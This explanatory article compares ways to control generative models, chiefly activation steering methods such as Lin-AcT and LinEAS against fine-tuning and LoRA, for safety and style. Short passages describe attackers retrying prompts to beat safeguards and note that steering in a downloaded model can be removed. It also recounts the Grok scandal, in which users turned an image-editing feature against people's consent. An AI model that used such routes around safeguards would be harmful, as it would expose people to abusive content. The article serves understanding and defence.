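# Why generative models need controllable steering for safe content and style exploration

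## What controlling a generative model means and why people want it

A generative model is a computer program that developers train on a very large collection of existing examples to produce new text, images, audio or video. Chatbots use language models, which write text, and many image generators use diffusion models, which turn a written description into a picture. Controlling such a model means changing how likely certain outputs are, so that it produces fewer insults or more watercolour-style images, for example, without changing its other abilities.

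Developers build some control into a model before they release it. Companies that deploy a model somebody else built, and people who use one, want further control, but few of them can afford to retrain it for every new need. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) name two such needs, safe content and tools that let users explore changes of style. The same techniques can serve both, but safety rules and style controls have to meet quite different standards, so a method can work well for one and badly for the other.

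### From prompt to text, from noise to image

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A three-hundred-word answer takes roughly four hundred such runs. Since each token affects the probabilities of later ones, an unlucky pick early on can make the whole paragraph worse.

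Within a single run, the program first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer is a mathematical function that takes in the numbers from the layer before and puts out new ones, and these intermediate numbers are the activations. Rodríguez and colleagues write the whole model as a chain of functions,

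$$o = f_{L+1}(f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x))\dots))$$

where x is the prompt, f₁ is the first layer and o is the output. For a language model the output is a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and the probability of a token v is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all of them, exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u).

The weights are the numbers inside the functions f, and there are often billions of them. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user and prompt. Activations differ from prompt to prompt and are discarded after each run, except for some that the program keeps for speed while it writes one answer.

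A diffusion model starts from the other end, with a picture that contains nothing. During training, developers take a real image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly one, where the image is almost clean, to nearly zero, where only noise remains. A network learns to estimate the noise from the mixture, the step number t and the image's caption. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes part of that estimate, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. A text encoder, usually a separate network, converts the user's prompt into vectors that the network uses at every step. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image and decompress it at the end.

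The denoising network also has layers, weights and activations. It computes new activations at every step, so a change to them affects the image repeatedly during generation.

### Four places to intervene

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe generation as a path through a landscape. A prompt changes where the path starts, further training reshapes the landscape, and steering deflects the path along the way without changing the landscape. Their scheme doesn't include a fourth point of control, after generation has ended, when someone looks at the result.

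Controlling a model through its input takes the least effort. A deployer adds an instruction before the user's prompt, or blocks certain requests before they reach the model. This needs no training and works even on models available only through a web service. A known weakness, which Ostermann and colleagues point out, is that small changes in phrasing or in the order of examples can change the model's behaviour.

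Control at the activations goes by the name of activation steering. The program changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights as they are. In the simplest version it adds a fixed direction v, the steering vector, to the activations h of a layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The number λ is the steering strength, and at zero nothing changes. Researchers usually get the steering vector v by comparing activations on examples that have a property with activations on examples that lack it. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial chatbots normally do not have.

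Fine-tuning controls a model through its weights by training it further. It can adjust all the weights or train a small addition to them, using either examples of good answers or people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. The change then applies to every prompt without further effort. Fine-tuning requires computing time and data, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it gains the new one.

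An output filter is a second program that inspects the finished text or image and either passes or discards it. The model can still produce the bad output. Sampling guidance acts between the activations and the output, adjusting the network's prediction at each step of generation. Prompts, filters, guidance and steering all count as post-hoc control, because a deployer can add them to a finished model without changing its weights.

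These places differ in how easily someone can undo the control. Ostermann and colleagues count reversibility as a merit of steering, particularly in safety-critical settings where an operator may need to switch an adaptation on or off immediately. This holds when the operator runs the model on its own servers. But if anyone can download the model, reversibility is a weakness, because a stranger can remove the steering as easily as the operator added it. Whether this matters depends on what the control is for.

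### A constraint and a dial

Safety is a constraint that should hold for every user, including those trying to break it. This means the probability of a harmful output must stay below some small number for every prompt. A low average across prompts is not enough, because an attacker can choose the prompts most likely to fail. Even a low rate on a single prompt gives limited protection if the attacker can retry. If a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts on average, and the failures are independent, someone who tries a thousand times gets through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

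An illustrator exploring styles needs a setting that changes the picture gradually and in a predictable direction while preserving its subject. She might ask for a harbour at dusk, set the watercolour control to 0.3, try 0.6, find that the boats are no longer recognisable, and go back to 0.5. Nobody is attacking the control, because she wants it to work, and a failure wastes only a few seconds. The expense of retraining is most a problem here because she will want dozens of styles, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

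Safety constraints and style controls affect each other, because a crude constraint also limits the styles a user can explore. A safeguard that removes all bare skin from an image model will stop some abuse, but it will also make the model useless for figure drawing. A good constraint must therefore leave harmless requests alone, a requirement that gets less attention. This is usually called preserving utility, where utility means what the model could do before the control was added.

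### Toxic text from harmless openings

The classic evidence that language models need a constraint comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages that Samuel Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. The researchers had language models of the day, including GPT-2, finish the sentences, then used an automatic classifier to score the openings and continuations for toxicity, meaning roughly rude, hateful or threatening language. The models sometimes produced toxic continuations even when the classifier rated the opening as harmless. The training text was a likely cause, since Gehman and colleagues also found toxic documents in the kind of web text that GPT-2's developers had used.

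Those models are outdated, but researchers still use the test. Rodríguez and colleagues gave 1,000 of the openings to four newer language models, including Gemma2-2B, Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B. They added 2,546 prompts from a 2024 collection, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity. Their steering method cut the toxicity of Gemma2-2B by a factor of 5.5, so the unsteered model must still have produced toxic text at a measurable rate. These are small models that anyone can download, and on the 2020 openings they only continue a sentence. The finding may not carry over to the large commercial chatbots, which have more safety training and added filters.

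### The Grok images

The strongest evidence for images comes from a real product, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which runs inside the social network X. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on the platform, according to the AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Some users had it remove people's clothes in pictures without their consent.

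Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these people presented as women. Children were among the victims. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, a figure from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

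Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quoted a public defence of Grok, which was that occasional "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" was to blame and that such bugs would be fixed immediately. That explanation fits the accounts poorly, because Vergnolle describes ordinary use of the button, with a picture and a few words of text.

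By 15 January X had announced a fix. Taylor Wessing noted reports that the fix covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok Assistant on X, and that it relied partly on blocking by country. Users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make swimwear images of real people that morning. This variation by interface and country suggests that X added controls around the model rather than changing its weights. A working control inside the model would have covered every interface that used it.

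After the fix, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented, as bdnews24.com recalled in *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). By October, SpaceXAI had further restricted the standalone Grok chatbot so that UK users could no longer view, generate or share pornographic content with it. Ofcom had by then gathered its evidence but was still deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, according to Vergnolle.

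### What European law now asks for

After the scandal, the EU's member states and the European Parliament explicitly banned the practice through a revision of the AI Act that was already under way. The ban, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

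A provider breaks the rule if producing such material is the system's purpose. The provider of a general-purpose image model also breaks it if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report. "This is not a strict prohibition," an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*. She is right in the sense that the law sets a standard for control.

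The regulation's preamble gives examples of suitable safeguards, most of which act at the places already described. Data cleaning and refusal training act on the weights, prompt guardrails on the input, and content classification and filtering on the output. Activation steering is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider that relied on steering would have to show that it works against foreseeable attempts to get round it. But the duty to correct reported misuse seems to favour controls that a provider can change within hours over ones that need a new training run.

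The ban also covers less than what angered the public. It leaves out partially nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so an altered photograph of an adult in a bikini would often be allowed under it. Such pictures were probably a good share of what AI Forensics counted. The ban also exempts cartoonish depictions, medical images and non-realistic artistic nudes. A provider that removes all nudity from its model therefore gives up more than this law requires.

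No control method can prevent some of the harm, because controls help only where the operator wants them, and some sites make abuse their business. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, although live manipulated images existed for only eight. They write that most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still reachable in the EU when the EU's ban on them took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

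### How researchers measure control

Four measures recur in studies of control, one for unwanted text, two for what remains of a language model's abilities, and one for images.

The toxicity rate is the share of a model's outputs that a classifier flags as toxic. Rodríguez and colleagues use an open-source classifier from the RoBERTa family of language models and report a separate rate for each of their two prompt collections. The rate doesn't measure text quality, so a model that outputs random words scores perfectly. For this reason, they discount the low toxicity of two rival methods that had damaged the model.

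Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. For a text of T tokens w₁ to w_T it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Rodríguez and colleagues compute perplexity on a fixed set of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences before and after adding a control, and a rise suggests that the control has damaged the model. This test doesn't measure the quality of the model's own writing, which can become repetitive or evasive even when the model still predicts Wikipedia text well.

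MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In the common "5-shot" form, five solved examples come before each question. Because each answer is a single letter, the exam does not detect damage to tone, long answers or instruction following.

CLIPScore compares an image with a text. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, one of which turns an image into a vector E_I while the other turns a text into a vector E_T. The score is

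$$\mathrm{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(E_I, E_T),\,0)$$

where the cosine is large when the two vectors point the same way. (Many papers report the bare cosine and leave out the factor of 2.5.) For style control, researchers can apply it twice, once with the name of the style, to see whether the style arrived, and once with the original prompt, to see whether the harbour is still there. It misses much of what a person would notice first, such as a hand with six fingers or a red boat where the prompt had a blue one.

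## The case for steering activations with a few examples

The case for controlling models efficiently through their activations comes mainly from two groups. At Apple, Pau Rodríguez, Xavier Suau and their colleagues build steering methods and publish the code. At Saarland University, a group around Simon Ostermann and Daniil Gurgurov compares steering with older ways of adapting a trained model and argues that it should be counted among them. Both groups care about how many resources it takes to change a model's behaviour for each new purpose.

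### Many wishes, few labels

Their argument begins with the size of models. Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, an article for general readers from April 2025, calls fine-tuning and RLHF "increasingly impractical as models grow in complexity". (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and further training rewards the kind they prefer.)

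The number of goals users may have matters at least as much as the size of the model. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a potentially infinite combination of these goals, far too many for a separate training run each.

Preference training also needs pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and for most goals nobody has such pairs. For example, a manufacturer that wants text in the tone of its old product manuals has the manuals and as much other text as it needs, but nobody has written two versions of each paragraph and marked the better one. Its examples are unpaired, meaning that items in one set don't correspond to items in the other. Someone must still sort the text into the two sets, but that is far less work than judging pairs.

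In the final version of *LinEAS*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues turn these points into a specification. Control should need only a small amount of unpaired data, take little compute to train and use, and preserve the quality of the output. Ostermann and colleagues would add that it should be adjustable and reversible.

Prompts already meet most of this specification, but Apple objects that words give only coarse control. A user can ask for a slightly more cartoonish picture but can't predict how much more cartoonish it will be.

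In their technical paper, Apple researchers Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) write that their steering method is no reason to give up on clean training data or on alignment during pre-training.

### A steering vector from two averages

The simplest method involves no training at all. A developer runs one set of examples through the model, perhaps a few dozen insults, and records the activations at a chosen layer. This is the source set, which the model should move away from. She does the same with a target set of harmless sentences. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector:

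$$v = m_{\text{target}} - m_{\text{source}}$$

Researchers call this a difference in means.

Ostermann and colleagues describe two well-known variants from 2023. Activation Addition takes the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", while Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs. Activation Addition can work with two pairs, but Contrastive Activation Addition usually needs dozens to hundreds, and Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that results varied too much below roughly 80 to 100 pairs. "A few examples" is therefore optimistic for this family of methods, though collecting a hundred sentences still takes only an afternoon.

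The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding the same list of numbers to the activations for every input can have a sensible effect. It holds that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so moving along a direction gives more or less of the concept. An early hint came in 2017, when Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a language model whose value they could fix to make the text more positive or more negative. The hypothesis probably doesn't hold for every concept, layer or model, but Ostermann and colleagues say they need only the weaker claim that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to have predictable effects.

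The steering strength λ is hard to choose in practice because the best value differs between models and layers. Rodríguez and colleagues encountered this problem with ITI-C, a method related to the difference in means that trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets and pushes activations at right angles to the boundary it finds. In the 2024 paper, they searched for the best strength for reducing toxic text in five combinations of model and layer type. The best values were 8, 13 and 1 on Gemma2-2B, and 3 and 1 on Llama3-8B. Anyone who moves such a vector to a new model, or even to a different part of the same model, has to search again.

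A fixed vector also moves every example by the same amount. Suppose one neuron, meaning one position in a layer's list of activations, has values 1, 2 and 3 on three source sentences and 4, 6 and 8 on three target sentences. The averages are 2 and 6, so the steering vector has a 4 in this position. Adding it to the source values gives 5, 6 and 7. The average now matches the target average, but the values are too close together, and the mean squared gap to the target is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 2/3.

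This matters because source and target activations can differ in spread, as Rodríguez and colleagues found when they plotted the spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B. A plain shift can therefore produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, which makes the response of those layers hard to predict.

### Activation Transport

The 2024 paper proposes Activation Transport, a method that borrows from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics concerned with turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, like reshaping a heap of sand with as little carrying as possible. This problem is hard in many dimensions but simple in one, where the optimal plan sends the smallest source value to the smallest target value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on.

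The examples don't need to be paired because the program sorts each neuron's values and matches them by rank. It matches the insult that activates a neuron least with the harmless sentence that activates it least, and it may match the same sentences differently for the next neuron.

The version that the researchers use, Lin-AcT, then fits a straight line through the matched values, with a scale ω and a shift b:

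$$T(z) = \omega z + b$$

The fit is ordinary least squares. With a and t for the sorted source and target values and m for their means,

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - m_a)(t_i - m_t)}{\sum_i (a_i - m_a)^2}, \qquad b = m_t - \omega m_a$$

For the example neuron, the distances from the mean are −1, 0 and 1 in the source and −2, 0 and 2 in the target. This gives ω = 4/2 = 2 and b = 6 − 2·2 = 2. The map 2z + 2 sends 1, 2 and 3 to 4, 6 and 8, and the gap closes completely. (The formula printed in the paper has the target values in the denominator, which looks like a misprint, since it would give a scale of ½ and leave a gap of 1.5.)

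Real activations rarely fit a line this well. If the target values were 4, 5 and 9, the best line would be 2.5z + 1, which gives 3.5, 6 and 8.5 and leaves a gap of 0.5, a quarter of what a plain shift would leave. Rodríguez and colleagues chose straight lines because most activations they looked at have a single peak. A neuron with two separate clusters of values would need a curved map.

Strength works differently here too. The program mixes the original value with the transported one:

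$$T_\lambda(z) = (1-\lambda)z + \lambda T(z)$$

At λ = 0 the activation doesn't change, and at λ = 1 it moves all the way to its target value. At λ = 0.5 the example values become 2.5, 4 and 5.5, each halfway between its original and target values. This gives developers a natural scale from 0 to 1 and a sensible default of 1. But later layers are nonlinear, so a picture at λ = 0.5 may look much more or much less than half like a watercolour.

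Experiments support the default strength of 1 fairly well. Across five settings, the best strength for Lin-AcT was 1 in four and 0.8 in the fifth, while the best for ITI-C ranged from 1 to 13. In another test, the researchers steered Gemma2-2B towards seven everyday concepts, including football, clouds and churches. The concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1 with Lin-AcT, 2.5 with a plain mean shift and 5 with ITI-C. The case for fitting a scale is weaker for reducing toxicity, where a mean shift with the same mixing formula did about as well as Lin-AcT.

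Some smaller design choices also matter. A sentence has many tokens, so each neuron has many values per sentence, which the program must reduce to one before fitting anything. Averaging over tokens lowered Gemma2-2B's score on the MMLU exam by about one point, while using only the last token lowered it by four to five. When the aim is to suppress something, the program also leaves values outside the range of the source examples unchanged. If a neuron's source values ran from 1 to 3, a value of 10 stays at 10, because the examples give no information about how to change it.

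### Why layers can't be treated separately

Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a map applied at one layer changes the input to every later map.

If a model's second layer copies the example neuron from the first, a developer who records activations in the unsteered model finds source values of 1, 2 and 3 and target values of 4, 6 and 8 at both layers. She therefore fits the map 2z + 2 at each layer. When the model runs with both maps, the first produces the correct values, 4, 6 and 8. The second layer copies these, and the second map turns them into 10, 14 and 18. Although each map fits its recorded data exactly, using both roughly quadruples the mean squared gap at the second layer, from about 17 without steering to about 67.

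Activation Transport avoids this by fitting the layers in sequence. It fits a map for the first layer, runs the examples again with that map in place, fits the second layer's map to the resulting activations, and continues through the last layer. In the copying model, the second layer would then need no correction. Rodríguez and colleagues write that this order gives stronger control than fitting all layers at once from unsteered activations. In their toxicity tests, however, the differences between the two methods were mostly smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

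Fitting in sequence leaves a subtler problem, because the program fits each early layer without accounting for what later layers will do with the result. Suppose the first layer has two neurons, x and y, and the second layer computes x − y. On the source sentences the pair takes the values (1, 1) and (3, 3), and on the target sentences (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each neuron taken alone has the values 1 and 3 in both sets, so the program leaves the first layer unchanged. At the second layer the source values are 0 and 0, while the target values are −2 and 2. No scale and shift can turn two identical numbers into two different ones, so by then it is too late to correct the difference.

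The map 4 − y would have solved the problem at the first layer. It swaps the second neuron's two values, so they are still 1 and 3 overall, but x − y becomes −2 and 2. However, the first layer's data alone doesn't favour this map over leaving the values unchanged.

### LinEAS fits all layers together

Linear end-to-end activation steering (LinEAS) is the Apple group's response to this problem. It keeps Activation Transport's maps, with one ω and one b per neuron, and its strength formula, but fits the maps at all layers at the same time to reduce a single total loss.

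That total is a distributional loss. For each neuron, the program sorts the source values and the target values and takes the mean squared gap between them, which in one dimension is the squared Wasserstein distance, a standard measure from optimal transport. It then adds up these gaps over all neurons and layers:

$$\mathcal{C} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{j=1}^{d_\ell} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde\xi^{(i)}_{\ell j} - \tilde\eta^{(i)}_{\ell j}\right)^2$$

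Here ℓ indexes the layers, j the neurons in a layer and i the rank after sorting. The ξ are source activations with every map up to that layer applied. The η are target activations in the unsteered model, which the program needs to compute only once. For the example neuron, the loss is 50/3 without steering, 2/3 with a mean shift and zero with the map 2z + 2.

Because ξ at a late layer depends on every earlier map, a change to the first layer's ω affects the loss at every other layer. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, computes how much each ω and b contributed to the total loss, and the program adjusts each one slightly to reduce that loss. In the toxicity experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times with 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The model's weights stay fixed. In the example with x − y, the map 4 − y now has a clear advantage,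 although gradual adjustment is not guaranteed to find it.

LinEAS still compares neurons one at a time, so it can detect a wrong combination of neuron values only if a later layer turns that combination into a wrong value in a single neuron. This is a deliberate compromise, because 32 sentences are far too few to estimate the joint distribution of thousands of neurons.

Rodríguez and colleagues blame separate fitting for the poor results of earlier methods on new inputs. Their evidence is indirect but suggestive. When they attached the maps to the normalisation layers of DeepSeek-7B, Lin-AcT left the model slightly more toxic than before, while LinEAS did not. The two methods gave much closer results when the maps were attached to the outputs of the attention blocks instead. Joint fitting seems to help most when a developer has picked a poor place to intervene, which is useful because nobody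 knows in advance which place is good.

A single loss also makes it possible to choose which neurons to steer. The researchers add a sparsity penalty for every departure from the map 1·z + 0, which changes nothing:

$$\gamma\left[\rho_1\sum_\ell\big(\|\omega_\ell-1\|_1+\|b_\ell\|_1\big)+\rho_G\sum_\ell\sqrt{d_\ell}\,\big(\|\omega_\ell-1\|_2+\|b_\ell\|_2\big)\right]$$

The first sum adds up the sizes of the individual changes and pushes many of them to exactly zero. The second treats the changes in each layer as a group and can set the whole group to zero. ρ₁ and ρ_G set the balance between the two sums, and γ sets their overall strength.

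A second neuron has source values of 1, 2 and 3 and nearly identical target values of 1.1, 2 and 2.9. The map 0.9z + 0.2 would match the targets perfectly, but it would reduce the loss by less than 0.01. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of change, the map would add 0.06 in penalties, so the program leaves this neuron unchanged. For the original neuron, 2z + 2 would add 0.6 in penalties but reduce the loss by almost 17.

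On Qwen-7B, the researchers could cut the steered neurons to about 1% of the total and keep roughly the same reduction in toxicity, while perplexity and MMLU scores improved. Their main comparison with other methods used no penalty, so those results don't depend on it. Using 100 steps gave only mild control of text, while using 10,000 gradually damaged the model's other abilities.

### The price in seconds and megabytes

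Rodríguez and colleagues measured how long each method takes to fit with 32 examples per set. They used reinforcement learning to train their strongest comparison, a LoRA (a small trainable addition to the weights). The reward came from the same toxicity classifier that later scored the results.

| Method | How it fits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ITI-C | a classifier, separately at each place of intervention | 4 s |
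| Lin-AcT | a direct formula, layer by layer | 16 s |
| LinEAS | 1,000 training steps, all layers together | 564 s |
| LoRA with reinforcement learning | repeated generation, scoring and weight updates | 5,940 s |

LinEAS is about ten times faster than the reinforcement-learning baseline and 35 times slower than Lin-AcT. These differences matter little for a single safety rule that a company fits once and uses for a year, since even the slowest method takes under two hours. They do matter for an illustrator who wants forty styles. If each style took as long to fit as the toxicity experiment, Lin-AcT would need 11 minutes, LinEAS a little over six hours and the baseline 66 hours.

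The baseline probably makes fine-tuning look slower than it has to be, because it uses reinforcement learning, which repeatedly generates text, scores it and updates the weights. Fine-tuning on fixed examples skips the generating and scoring and is usually quicker. On the other hand, the 5,940 seconds leave out the time human judgements would take, because an existing classifier could replace them, and no such classifier exists for the tone of old product manuals.

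LinEAS also needs backpropagation, so it lacks an advantage that Apple had earlier claimed for steering. Backpropagation takes more memory than running a model because the program must keep intermediate results from every layer. Rodríguez and colleagues hope for methods that can be trained on a user's own device. According to a note with the code for *LinEAS* (2025), 50 steps are enough for good results with most image styles, which would make training much shorter. But its developers tested this on an A100, a data-centre processor, with 80 gigabytes of memory.

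The number of examples has also fallen. In the 2024 paper, Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences per set for each everyday concept and 2,048 prompts for image styles, although Apple's article reports 32 prompts per style. With LinEAS, 32 per set became the standard. The examples for styles are prompts rather than pictures. The researchers take ordinary captions, add words such as "watercolor" to make the target set, and record how the model's activations differ. Steering can therefore bring out only styles that the model can already draw when prompted. Its advantage over a prompt is that the user can adjust the strength of the style on a sliding scale.

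The fitted maps take up little space. Lin-AcT on 52 layers of Gemma2-2B, with 2,304 activations in each, stores two numbers per activation, or 0.91 megabytes in total. Applying the maps takes one multiplication and one addition per steered activation, far less than the model's own arithmetic. This is a strong reason to prefer steering to keeping a fully retrained copy of the model for each purpose, but only a weak reason to prefer it to LoRA. On the same model, Rodríguez and colleagues trained 0.24 million parameters for LinEAS and 0.8 million for LoRA, and hundreds of either would be easy to store.

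A developer can remove even the small amount of computation that steering adds, provided the strength stays fixed. If the layer before the map computes Wx + c and the strength is 0.5, the example map turns the result into 1.5(Wx + c) + 1. A layer with weights 1.5W and constant 1.5c + 1 gives the same answer, so the developer can write those values into the model and delete the map. But the developer can then no longer adjust the strength, and undoing the change requires the original values of W and c.

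### Eight criteria, with steering in the middle

Ostermann and colleagues compare the main adaptation methods more broadly, rating them on eight criteria. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, whether it acts on weights, inputs or activations. The criteria include reliability, which means stable results on repeated and similar inputs; specificity, which means changing the intended behaviour without disturbing others; and composability, which means that several adaptations can work together.

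Adapters are small trained modules between the layers of a frozen model, and soft prompts are trained vectors placed before the user's text. Optimisation-based steering, such as LinEAS, learns its intervention by training. Dictionary-based steering trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into thousands of features, and then turns individual features up or down.

In the table, + means that studies commonly demonstrate the quality, − means that they regularly report a limitation or drawback, and 0 means that the evidence is mixed, thin, or dependent on the task.

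| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Specificity | Compute efficiency | Data efficiency | Composability | Usability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
| Full fine-tuning, RLHF | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| Adapters | + | + | 0 | + | − | + | − | + |
| Soft prompts | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | − | + |
| LoRA | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | − | + |
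| Steering: difference in means | + | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| Steering: optimisation-based | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Steering: dictionary-based | 0 | + | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | + |

Ostermann and colleagues call these ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They drew them from published results and ran no experiments of their own.

Specificity is the only column that separates steering from every other method. All three kinds of steering have a plus there, and nothing else does. The total number of plus signs doesn't favor steering, since prompting, adapters, soft prompts, LoRA and difference-in-means steering have five each. Reversibility doesn't distinguish steering either, since every method except full fine-tuning and RLHF has a plus there.

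That makes specificity the most important rating in the table, and it may be too high. It rests partly on the finding that Contrastive Activation Addition lowered MMLU scores by only 2–4%, a drop some deployers would not call negligible. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) added a gate that sets the steering strength for each token, because uniform steering harms inputs that need no correction.

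The two zeros for efficiency in the optimisation-based row may underrate LinEAS. They are based on a different method, ReFT, which needs about as much training data as adapters or LoRA. A rating of LinEAS, which uses 32 examples per set, would probably include a plus for data.

The zeros for usability seem fair. A developer still has to find a suitable layer and strength, often with her own code, and Ostermann and colleagues note that steering has no software library as mature as those for LoRA. The field is young. They counted 3 abstracts that mentioned steering at the main language-technology conferences and NeurIPS in 2020, and 188 in 2025, when almost 1,800 mentioned prompting.

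Ostermann and colleagues also suggest editing the weights for global, permanent changes, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the context. By this advice, steering suits an illustrator's watercolour control, but a safety rule that must hold for every user at all times seems better built into the weights. They do include safety enforcement among the uses of steering, but add that steering doesn't guarantee robustness or safety by itself and should operate inside a larger system of checks and monitoring.

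## The case for fine-tuning and preference training

Training suits a safety rule that must hold for every user at all times, because a change to the weights is present on every run, whichever app sends the prompt. The model also needs no extra code or computing time, and a downloaded copy contains no separate piece for a stranger to delete. Steering at a fixed strength can share most of these advantages, since a developer can write the steering maps into the weights. The case for training therefore rests more on what a model can learn from it.

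Training can teach a model to consider context. An insult is harmful in a reply to a customer, but a summary of a harassment case may have to quote it, and a researcher may want hundreds of insults to train a toxicity detector. A fixed steering vector pushes the activations by the same amount in all three cases. Training on examples of all three adjusts millions or billions of weights, which can make the model respond differently to the same words depending on the surrounding text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the detector example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They stopped asking people to mark potentially harmful outputs because it took too much guessing about how somebody would use the text.

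"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" introduced InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3 using human judgements. The paper is old now, but it shows that a single course of training can change several behaviours. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the source text, the InstructGPT models added unsupported information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also followed explicit limits more reliably, such as a maximum number of paragraphs.

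The gains in safety were smaller. On openings from RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Labellers had put helpfulness to the user first during training, so the model learned to follow instructions. These results reflect what OpenAI rewarded more than what training can achieve, but such a model is far from a safeguard that withstands deliberate attempts to break it.

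### Learning from written answers

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of training. A developer collects prompts and writes a good answer to each. The program computes the probability the model gives to each token of the written answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer and θ the weights. A token with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The program goes through the examples repeatedly, 16 times in InstructGPT's case.

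Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs far more memory than running the model, because the program must also store a gradient and some running statistics for each weight. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the requirement at roughly ten times as many accelerators as generating text with the same model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

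$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. *LoRA* (2021) reports that on GPT-3 the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

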